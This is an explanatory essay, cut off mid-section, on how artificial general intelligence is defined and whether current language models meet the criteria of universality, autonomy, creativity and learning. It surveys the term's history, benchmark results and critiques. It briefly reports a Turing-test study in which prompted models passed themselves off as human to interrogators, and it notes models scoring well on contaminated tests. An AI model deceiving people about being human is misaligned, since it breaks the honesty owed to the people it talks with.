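# Defining artificial general intelligence by universality, autonomy, creativity and learning, and whether current AI models meet the definition

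## What the four criteria mean and where they come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broad ability like a person's, rather than skill at one job. Several of the largest AI companies intend to build it, and some people think they already have. A common, more specific definition is AI that is universal (able to take on any kind of task), autonomous (able to act on its own), creative (able to make new things that are worth having) and able to learn. Each of these criteria has a weaker and a stronger reading, and much of the disagreement about today's models comes from people using different readings.

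### How the term arose

Researchers aimed to build general machines from the beginnings of AI research in the 1950s, but this proved very hard. During the 1970s and 1980s most researchers retreated to special-purpose programs, according to *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), a web introduction to the field by a computer scientist at Temple University.

The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, worried that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would set off an uncontrollable arms race. Gubrud used the term for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in nearly any industrial or military job, from running a mine to planning a battle, but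 need not be "conscious". Gubrud also imagined a fully automated war machine that commanders could order into action without resistance. Such a machine would carry out tasks autonomously but would not choose them.

Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends to ask for a less controversial title. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that the problem with "Real AI" was that narrow AI is real AI too. Another option was the inventor Ray Kurzweil's term "strong AI", but it implied that existing programs were weak, even though one of them, Deep Blue, had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess. Philosophers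 also already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds.

Gubrud's earlier use became known only later. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the term, Legg recalls that a stranger joined an online discussion around 2005 and said the phrase was his, and that the group wondered who he was.

The term "artificial general intelligence" began partly as a criticism of existing AI research. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after projects like Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, considered the term "a pejorative" that divided colleagues into those doing serious work and those wasting their time. Bryson has a point, since some of the research on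 games dismissed as frivolous later helped the whole field.

### The four properties

The four-part list is best read as a composite of criteria that many definitions mention. No one is clearly the author of this exact version.

**Universality** is the breadth of tasks and settings in which a system performs competently, including ones its builders did not have in mind. A good office assistant has it to a fair degree because the same person can draft a letter, spot an error in a budget and work out how to get a visitor from the airport during a rail strike. A chess engine lacks it, even though it plays far better than any human. Baum and Villasenor (2023) point out in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* that a chess engine is no use for writing an essay on the causes of the First World War.

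Wang distinguishes several readings of how broad a "general" system must be. The usual reading in arguments about language models covers every problem that humans can solve. A mathematical reading covers every problem that any computer could solve, which is precise but leads to ideal designs that no one can run. A looser reading requires only that the system can *try* any problem it can be given. In 2007, Wang and Goertzel asked for "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", and explicitly rejected a fourth version that critics sometimes attack, a machine that solves everything.

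That last clause brings in a second criterion, learning, because the universality of a system that cannot learn is limited to what its builders put into it beforehand.

**Autonomy**, in the ordinary sense, is the ability to carry a task through without human help. A plumber who is told that a kitchen tap drips can find the cause, fetch a part, discover it is the wrong size, and go back for another. A thermostat also works unsupervised, but its task has a single step, switching the heating on or off according to the temperature, and it keeps doing this even if the boiler breaks. In the stronger sense, autonomy means choosing one's own goals, as the plumber does when deciding to give up plumbing and open a restaurant. A system could be excellent at completing tasks without help and still have no ability to choose its own goals.

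**Creativity** means producing ideas or works that are both new and valuable. A cook who turns leftovers into a good dish without a recipe does this on a small scale. A program that picks letters and spaces at random can produce about 10^143 different strings of 100 characters, so almost everything it prints is new to the world, but almost all of it is worthless. A photocopier can produce something valuable, but not something new. In the hard cases between these extremes, people have to decide who judges the value and whether a work must be new to everyone or only to its maker.

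**Learning ability** is the ability to acquire skills or knowledge from experience and keep them. For example, a new cashier who needs help with refunds on Monday can do them alone by Thursday. A chatbot with no memory between sessions comes close but does not qualify. If you teach it the rules of a card game you have just made up, it may play well for the rest of the conversation, but you will have to teach it again in a new session the next day.

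### Other lists of traits

*Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023) also names four traits, though different ones. It describes a generally intelligent agent as one that can perform unlimited tasks, generates new tasks for itself, has a value system that drives it to generate them, and has a model of the world. The paper compares this to building with LEGO. The world model represents the bricks and how they fit together, the value system selects a castle from everything that could be built, and the agent sets itself one small task after another until the castle is finished. In this account, the value system and world model underlie the other two traits. The paper argues for learning separately, on the grounds that real knowledge takes trial and error as well as reading.

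Ma and colleagues set no limit on the number of tasks because any finite number looks arbitrary. If a system is not generally intelligent after N tasks, they see no reason to think that task N+1 will make it so. This is a fair objection to checklists, but nobody can test a system on infinitely many tasks, so anyone who wants evidence still has to rely on a sample. *Exploring Human-Machine Coexistence in Symmetrical Reality* (2026) gives a shorter version of the same account, with values, self-generated tasks, and generalisation from one task to another through learning.

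The philosopher Yoshihiro Maruyama's 2020 list, which Baum and Villasenor summarise, is longer and more demanding. It has eight conditions: logic, autonomy, resilience, integrity, morality, emotion, embodiment and embeddedness. Embodiment is having a physical form that helps the system learn about the world. Embeddedness is being part of a society and its culture. Maruyama allowed that some of the conditions might be too strong. Autonomy is the only one of the eight that the four criteria also include by name.

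*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a briefing published in September 2025 by the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, describes which traits different groups associate with AGI. Researchers stress cognitive flexibility, autonomous learning and transfer between tasks, while companies stress performance and broad applicability. Science fiction emphasizes emotional depth and machines with their own goals, and the general public tends to expect consciousness. The briefing's own short definition describes systems that process information, learn and act flexibly, autonomously and across contexts. It does not include creativity, which appears among the briefing's open philosophical questions.

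| Source | Universality | Autonomy | Creativity | Learning | Body | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nanotechnology and International Security* | Nearly any industrial or military job | Yes, under orders | Not listed | Acquires general knowledge | Not required | Not required |
| Ma and colleagues | Unlimited tasks | Sets its own tasks | Not listed | Argued for separately | Interaction with objects, perhaps simulated | Not listed |
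| Maruyama, in Baum and Villasenor | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Through embodiment | Yes | Not listed, but emotion is |
| Plattform Lernende Systeme | Across contexts | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |

Autonomy is in every row, breadth and learning are in most, and creativity appears least often. But Sharma, in *Towards Generally Intelligent Machines*, a University of Georgia thesis, proposes that being creative in a wide variety of environments is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) lists invention as one of four elements of intelligence, along with inference, self-awareness and embodiment. Other researchers may leave creativity out because they see it as a result of the other criteria. A system that could do any task would have to be able to do those that call for new ideas.

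The sources also agree less about autonomy than they seem to. Ma and colleagues want an agent that sets its own tasks. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) treats making new goals as a human trait that intelligence does not require. On this view, an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could still count as intelligent if it reaches its goals effectively.

The same paper argues that intelligence doesn't need a body. It describes intelligence as made up of motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience, and argues that none of these requires a body, though intelligence does need grounding, meaning some tie between symbols and the things they stand for. Software agents, for example, have learned good strategies by trial and error in simulated worlds. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesises that intelligence does need a body.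 Its main evidence is that humans and other animals, the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent, all have bodies. This is suggestive, but those agents also share an evolutionary history, so it is very hard to tell whether intelligence requires a body or these agents just happen to have one.

Many definitions also dropped the need for a body because robotics proved difficult. Mitchell notes in Scientific American that AGI lost its link to the physical world once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling with objects. The standard narrowed from "what a human could do" to what a human could do at a computer with an internet connection.

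People disagree about consciousness along similar lines. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's researchers require neither consciousness nor a body for AGI. Kyambadde (2023), in *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, argues that felt experience is integral to the kind of autonomy that general intelligence shows in people. The four-part definition leaves consciousness out, which has the advantage that an observer can check all four criteria. It still leaves room for Kyambadde's view, because if felt experience is necessary for autonomy, observers should see systems without it keep falling short on autonomous tasks.

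### OpenAI's charter definition

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, whose 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...".

The definition explicitly requires autonomy. It covers universality only in part, because "most economically valuable work" is very wide but measures breadth by what people pay for. A system could qualify while being very bad at comforting a friend. The definition doesn't mention creativity or learning. One can argue that it implies them, since it is hard to see how a system would outperform research chemists without having ideas. But it doesn't strictly require learning on the job. A system that its company retrained and released again every few months would qualify if it did the work better than people.

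The charter also sets a required level of performance, which the four-part definition does not. Baum and Villasenor observe that other well-known definitions require a system only to match humans, while OpenAI's requires it to outperform them. They also compared the wording with a list of the most common jobs in the United States in March 2023, which began with cashiers, food preparation workers and stocking associates. Most of the top ten involve manual work, so the charter, read literally, requires very good robots as well as very good software. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, avoids this problem in *AGI*, its short survey of definitions, by limiting its own definition to non-physical work done at an expert level, including projects that last for months.

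OpenAI's wording has varied. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of autonomy, and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the mission without defining the term. A lot of money once depended on whether OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. According to Huxiu, such a declaration by OpenAI's board would have ended Microsoft's contractual rights to later technology, until in April 2026 the companies replaced that trigger with fixed dates.

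### How a language model works, and how it becomes an agent

People now apply these definitions mostly to large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called weights. Before training, both the weights and the output are random.

Training begins with prediction. The training software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and shows the network a passage. The network gives a probability to every token that might come next. If the passage is "the cat sat on the", the next word is "mat", and the network gave "mat" a probability of 10%, the software computes a penalty of about 2.3, the negative natural logarithm of that probability. At 50% the penalty would be about 0.7, and at 100% zero. The software then calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the penalty, and adjusts them all very slightly.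 After trillions of tokens the network has become very good at continuing text, which has required it to learn a great deal about grammar, facts and how arguments usually proceed.

This produces a network that continues text well but is not yet a good assistant, so developers train it further on examples of helpful answers. They also give it tasks and score its attempts, either by asking people which answer they prefer or by checking automatically whether the code runs or the sum is correct. Each round adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

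After the developers release the model, its weights normally stay fixed. To answer a question, the model reads everything in the session so far, produces one token, adds it to the text and repeats. It can still adapt through in-context learning. For example, after reading three sentences that use an invented word, it will often use the word correctly in a fourth. This adaptation depends entirely on the text in the session, so it is lost when that text is removed.

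A model by itself only produces output. To make it act, developers wrap it in a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. Suppose someone wants a bug fixed:

1. The harness sends the model the goal and a list of available tools.
2. The model writes a request to open a certain file.
3. The harness recognises the request, opens the file and adds the contents to the session.
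4. The model proposes a change and asks for the tests.
5. The harness makes the change, runs the tests and pastes in the error message.

The loop repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out. A model that works towards a goal in steps like this is an agent.

A speaker at the World Science Festival attributed most of the AI progress of the last couple of years to sources other than scaling, especially harnesses, which add loops, conditionals and code interpreters to a model. If that is even partly right, a test score measures the model and harness together, and the same model can look more or less autonomous depending on its harness.

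A harness can also save notes to a file and load them in the next session, which makes up for some of the forgetting. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) objects that the same unchanged model still processes this information in the same way, so agents lack continual learning (learning that happens during use and lasts beyond the session). But people rely on notebooks too, and experiments can partly show how far good notes can stand in for changed weights.

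People still disagree about whether to call current AI models generally intelligent, even knowing how the models work. Some think they already qualify because they can do so much that once seemed to require a human mind. Others think the models lack something essential, such as lasting learning or contact with the physical world. Some researchers, including some at Google DeepMind, would rather measure generality by degrees than set a single threshold. Some critics think the term is too vague for a yes-or-no answer.

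## The case that general intelligence has already arrived

People who think AGI has arrived point to how many different things one model can do, including things nobody trained it for, and argue that this breadth is what "general" means. They rarely claim that today's models do everything well, but they think a general intelligence can have faults, just as a forgetful person can still be intelligent.

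### "Sparks" of AGI in GPT-4

This case first drew wide attention in March 2023 with *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft Research. After months of experiments with an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI was still refining, they concluded that one could reasonably view the model as an early but incomplete AGI. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 psychologists, which describes it as a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience.

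Ordinary benchmarks were not much use to the Microsoft researchers testing GPT-4. The model was trained on a large part of the internet, and they did not know which part, so its training data might have included any published exam question along with the answer. They therefore worked more like psychologists interviewing a subject, inventing strange tasks and then changing them to see whether the model could still do them.

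In the best-known example, the researchers asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language that builds pictures from commands such as "put an ellipse here". Their version of GPT-4 could not take in images, but it wrote code for a crude, recognisable unicorn. Because GPT-4 might have copied the code, the researchers altered it, deleted the part that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to put the horn back. GPT-4 put it on the head, which meant working out from the code where the head was.

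The other examples were deliberately varied:

- Asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, GPT-4 laid the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and rested the laptop on them. An earlier ChatGPT model had suggested balancing eggs on the nail.
- It proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers in a poem in which every line rhymed.
- In one story, Alice saves a photo in a shared folder and Bob moves it without telling her. GPT-4 correctly said that Alice would look in the original folder. Psychologists use stories like this to test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs.
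- On 100 programming problems that appeared online after the training data ended, it solved 38% at the first attempt, about the same as the website's human users.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also describes GPT-4's limits. GPT-4 gave 88 as the answer to 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, which is 92, and it got only 58% of such sums right even when all the numbers were below ten. It did far better when it wrote out the steps. A model produces one token at a time, so if it answers immediately, it has to choose its answer before it has written any working. The paper treats this as part of a wider weakness in planning ahead. Developers have since trained models to write long working before they answer, which has mostly fixed the arithmetic. The paper also says that GPT-4 had no motivation or goals of its own, and that it largely lacked the last part of the psychologists' definition, learning from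 experience, because its weights did not change with use.

Critics mostly attacked the method, which "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" itself calls "somewhat subjective and informal". Outsiders could not repeat the experiments, because OpenAI never released the version of the model that was tested, and the public version behaved differently after further safety training. Microsoft had also invested billions in OpenAI. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that big companies were using research papers as public relations.

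Hand-picked examples are a problem here because they can make an unreliable ability look reliable. If a model succeeds at a certain kind of task one time in five and researchers try ten such tasks, the chance that they have at least one success to publish is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The unicorn is still decent evidence against pure memorisation, since even one success at a new task needs some explanation, but it is very weak evidence of how often GPT-4 would succeed.

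### Generality as open-ended use

Later in 2023, the computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a fellow at Stanford University, dropped the word "early". In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, and its successors are enormously better, but it was already general in the sense that users could program it to do new kinds of calculation, which earlier machines did not allow.

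Their test for generality is whether a system can do tasks that its designers never had in mind. A narrow system does only the jobs that engineers chose and prepared data for, while a language model takes on whatever its user can describe. One of their examples is a request for "equiantonyms", an invented word for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". Nobody built a model to find them, but a user can define the word and ask for some. The writers think this in-context learning is especially important because it extends a model's range from what was in its training data to anything a user can put into words. They also list four other kinds of breadth, in topics, tasks, languages, and modalities such as text, images and sound.

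They offer four explanations for why most commentators disagreed: reasonable distrust of the tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a wish to see humans as special, and worry about the economic effects. Only the first bears on whether the claim is true, and they partly accept it. They note that a model can pass a law exam without being fit to practise law, because developers often tune models narrowly to the exam's style of question. A person who passes usually knows much more than the exam covered.

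Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply to rival theories largely by separating two kinds of criticism. An empirical critic says that a certain design will not work, and a good enough test result refutes that. A prescriptive critic says that a system does not count as generally intelligent unless its builders made it in a certain way, whatever it can do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject the second kind. They think that if a system passes a test without deserving to, people should improve the test.

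Their central claim is that models perform competently at "pretty much any information task that can be done by humans", provided that people can pose the task in ordinary language and measure the result. This restriction excludes a lot of what people do at work. For example, nobody has a good way to score how well someone decides which project a team should drop, or how well they keep an unhappy client over two years. The ENIAC comparison is also weaker than it seems. There is a mathematical proof that a programmable computer can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, but nobody has an equivalent proof that a model which accepts any request can carry it out well.

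### Is language an "AGI-complete" task?

It is still a little odd that learning to predict text could produce anything like general intelligence. In an early 2026 interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, Agüera y Arcas recalled leading a Google team in 2015 that predicted the next word for phone keyboards. Apparently nobody on the team expected the work to lead to general intelligence. Late-night conversations with LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, changed Agüera y Arcas's mind in 2021. LaMDA was very weak by today's standards, but it could explain why a joke was funny, write a short working function that was not in its training data, and apply a term that its user had just made up.

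Agüera y Arcas now explains this by saying that language carries information about nearly everything people think about, so a system that predicts it well enough has to learn about those things too. Take the sentence "The bus left at 9:40 and took 35 minutes, so we arrived at". A model that knew only grammar could predict that a time comes next, but predicting 10:15 requires addition. Predicting other sentences requires knowing some physics, or why someone is angry. This would make language an "AGI-complete" task, a term modeled on one from computer science. A system that completely mastered such a task would have the abilities needed for every other intellectual task.

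The main objection is that fluent language is weak evidence of intelligence, because language and reasoning are separable in the human brain. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, can still do arithmetic, play chess and work out cause and effect. Other people speak fluently but reason poorly. Brain scans by Evelina Fedorenko at MIT and others show that the brain's language areas are mostly quiet while people do sums or logic puzzles.

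The aphasia cases show that people can reason without language, whereas the "AGI-complete" argument is that predicting language requires reasoning. People who speak fluently but reason badly are a better counterexample, but they would also be bad at predicting the next line of a physics textbook. The argument is therefore plausible for a perfect predictor. Real models are imperfect and can use shortcuts in place of understanding, so we still have to test what they learned. Agüera y Arcas concedes some of this, saying that a model trained only on text has a poorer grasp of three-dimensional space than one that also learned from video, and that very long sessions have not proved to be a substitute for long-term memory.

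### The argument in Nature

The most careful version of the case is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (February 2026), in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes. The four authors, from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, developed the argument together at the University of California San Diego and wrote the article as an invited comment for *Nature*.

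They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They also assume that people have general intelligence, so an ordinary person must be able to meet the standard. Nobody is good at everything; Einstein, for example, could not have been expected to translate Finnish. They therefore require breadth (ability across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those fields), as Erika Johnson explains in a University of California article about the work. They do not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike way of thinking, or abilities beyond any human's.

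The authors then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, the Turing-test tier, includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judge that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third because hardly any humans reach it.

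#### The Turing test result

The clearest evidence for the lowest tier comes from the same university. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report running a version of the game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. They first released their main result in March 2025. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the Nature article.)

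In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with two "witnesses" at once, a person and a machine, both trying to seem human. After five minutes the interrogator had to say which was the person. Someone guessing at random would pick the machine half the time. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who played about 1,000 games. Some models received only background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to play a fairly introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

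| Machine witness | Persona? | Length of game | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
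| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did. The longer games, with 205 new participants, suggest that the short length of the five-minute games does not fully explain this result.

However, the test is a poor measure of intelligence. GPT-4o was far more capable than ELIZA but did no better. The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some correctly identified the human because that witness didn't know something. This was among the more reliable clues, so knowing a lot could be a disadvantage. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", which is also why the persona matters. GPT-4.5 could act like a convincing teenager when told to, but it did not work out for itself that this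 would help it win.

Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks cannot fully explain the result, because the machine had to beat a real person in every game it won. That seems right, and the result supports Chen and colleagues' use of it, since they claim only that it shows models can hold an adequate conversation. The argument for general intelligence depends much more on the expert tier.

#### From performance to intelligence

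Chen and colleagues argue by inference to the best explanation, and do not think any single result proves general intelligence. A doctor reasons the same way when diagnosing the one illness that would account for all of a patient's symptoms. After watching a new coworker fix a spreadsheet, calm an angry customer and spot a flaw in a plan, we conclude that the coworker is intelligent because that explains all of it, and we do so without examining their brain. They say we should judge machines by the same kind of evidence.

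In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous post about the article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that the same behaviour can support different conclusions depending on what produced it. His example is a giant look-up table that stores a good reply to every possible message, and so would converse perfectly without being intelligent. When a person gives a good answer, we know that a human brain produced it, and we know roughly what that involves from our own case. We also know that a language model came about very differently. Maudlin thinks taking this into account is ordinary good reasoning rather than bias against machines.

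The look-up table shows that a system could in principle behave intelligently without being intelligent, but no real system could work that way. There are about 10^143 possible messages of just 100 letters and spaces, and only around 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A model that handles messages it has never seen must be using a more compact method than looking up answers. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossibly large, but replies that language models show how a much smaller unintelligent system can produce good answers. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, makes a related objection based on how the models work. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, he argues that Chen and colleagues mistake ever better statistical approximation for intelligence.

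#### Replies to other objections

Chen and colleagues answer most other objections by distinguishing what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have. One objection is that models "hallucinate", or confidently state falsehoods. Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and biases, often assert them just as confidently, and are still considered generally intelligent.

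This shows that making errors does not rule out intelligence. But as one Daily Nous reader pointed out, a philosophy professor can usually tell you which questions are outside their expertise, and you could check whether those are the ones they get wrong. The reader thinks a model's errors are much harder to predict. If so, a professor would be more useful than a model with the same overall error rate, because you would know when to check the professor's answers.

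The authors also reject, on similar grounds, the objection that models lack a sense of self. A stable sense of who one is could be a normal part of human life without being necessary for solving problems. A person with severe amnesia who cannot form new memories, for example, may lose much of their sense of a continuing life story, yet still do a crossword or follow an argument. That person would find it very hard to hold down a new job, however, so the comparison supports the authors' claim about intelligence more than it supports the expectation that AGI will replace workers.

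Their reply on autonomy matters most for the four-part definition. They agree that current models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually start work only when a user gives them a task. They compare models to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked. They argue that such an oracle would be intelligent, and that intelligence therefore does not require autonomy. Will Conner, another reader, thought this conclusion was hasty, because a *generally* intelligent system plausibly must be able to form new goals when its situation changes.

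Chen and colleagues may be right about intelligence, but their conclusion is not about AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, which has to be "highly autonomous". An oracle that never acts could meet the Nature article's definition but not the charter's. Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed a similar inconsistency within the article itself, which defines general intelligence by the tasks humans can do but later calls it human-centred bias to insist on tasks that need a body.

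### September 2026: "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, joined the academics making this argument when the company released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. He told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He expected people to later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. In support, he stressed Astra's skill at operating a computer, including filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often much faster than a person could. His claim covers acting as well as answering, so it goes beyond the oracle in the Nature article.

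A few days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Semafor had already reported in the spring that Huang and the physicist who invented the term, presumably Mark Gubrud, had said AGI was here. Nvidia and OpenAI both profit from excitement about AI, and Nvidia is one of OpenAI's major partners. This doesn't make them wrong, but it is a good reason to look for evidence beyond their word.

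Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, was sceptical, and told Information Age that people would surely find trivial tasks that Astra fails and an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, but Chen and colleagues would say that this is the wrong standard, since many adults also fail at some things an eight-year-old can do.

The AGI Society, which runs the field's main conference and journal, tried to check the claims more systematically in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). It noted that neither executive gave a definition or a test, so it compared what Astra had demonstrated with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, separating what Astra did from what other models did.

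| Ability | Test or achievement | Result | Which system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics problems | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Working at a command line | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Very hard academic questions, with tools | Humanity's Last Exam | 57.2% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Automation tasks | AutomationBench | 41.4% | GPT-6 Astra |
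| Passing as human in conversation | Turing's imitation game | Passed, with a persona | Earlier GPT models |
| Originating things its designers cannot account for | Lovelace Test | Prior evidence only | Earlier GPT models |
| Solving a famous open problem | Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness | Proposed solution | A stronger internal OpenAI model |

Astra also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. But ARC Prize, which made the test, explicitly declines to call Astra AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, partly because the games are much tidier than the real world.

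The scores support a high level of ability across a wide range of computer work, much more than the Microsoft team could show for GPT-4, but they vary widely. A model that solves nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems and fails more than half of a set of automation tasks has broad abilities, but its strengths are very different from a person's. Agüera y Arcas describes human and machine abilities as both jagged, like two keys whose teeth do not line up.

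Astra has not been tested on large parts of the older proposals. The AGI Society lists several tests that require a body. In the Coffee Test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot must walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. In the Robot Student Test, a machine must enrol at a university, take classes and earn a degree. None of the scores in the table involves a physical machine. The society also lists ten very different tasks from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus pointed to that list in reply to Huang.

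The Navier–Stokes entry is the easiest in the table to misread because it involves two models. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI proposed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids. If correct, the proof would be the kind of breakthrough that Chen and colleagues put in their superhuman tier. But a different model produced it, and Astra converted it into a form that a computer could check. By OpenAI's account, the company therefore has a stronger model than Astra. The proof, the Turing test result and the benchmark scores came from several systems, so they should not all be credited to Astra.

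## The case that current models lack something essential

Most critics of the claim that AGI has arrived accept that language models can do many things. They doubt that this shows general intelligence, either because tests miss the abilities that matter most or because a model can reach correct answers in the wrong way.

### Statistical approximation

In February 2026 *Nature* published a short reply to Chen and colleagues by Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, Valerio Capraro, who studies human behaviour in Milan, and Gary Marcus. The longer version that Marcus posted online makes roughly this argument:

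1. AGI originally meant flexible, reliable ability across many environments, including unfamiliar ones.
2. Benchmarks mostly test separate skills under controlled conditions, and developers can train models to do well on them.
3. Two systems can give the same answers by very different processes, so matching human answers does not show that a system has human abilities.
4. Outside the tests, current models are brittle, inconsistent and dependent on people.
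5. Good benchmark results therefore do not show general intelligence, and current models do not have it.

The first three premises support only the first half of the conclusion, that the case for AGI is unproven. The second half depends on the fourth premise, which is about how well models perform and so can go out of date.

On the first premise, the three critics cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They think later definitions based on economically useful work weaken the term. But the history doesn't really support them, because Gubrud's 1997 definition, the first known, was largely about industrial and military jobs.

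The second premise is much stronger. Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, gives several examples. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems from before its training cutoff and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that its training data included the earlier ones. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The answer is 190 whatever their size, but all the models in the 2025 tests did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals.

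Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus support the third premise with an experiment from the 1960s in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. The pigeons matched human answers without most of what a human knows about people. Mitchell gives a clearer example, a neural network from 2018 that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones. It relied partly on rulers, which doctors more often put next to malignant lesions. It would have seemed good at diagnosis until someone tested it on a photograph of a harmless mole beside a ruler. A bad method usually gives wrong answers in some cases, but testers have to know which cases to try.

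The critics support the fourth premise partly with economic evidence. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. Another report found that only a minority of firms were getting meaningful returns from AI. The critics find these results hard to reconcile with general intelligence. However, firms can take years to reorganise around a new technology, and estimates published in 2025 predate the models of 2026.

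### The news-source study

The critics' main experimental evidence is a study, co-written by Quattrociocchi, of how people and models judge news websites. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) first gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked them to classify each site as reliable or unreliable. The researchers compared the models' answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites by fixed standards.

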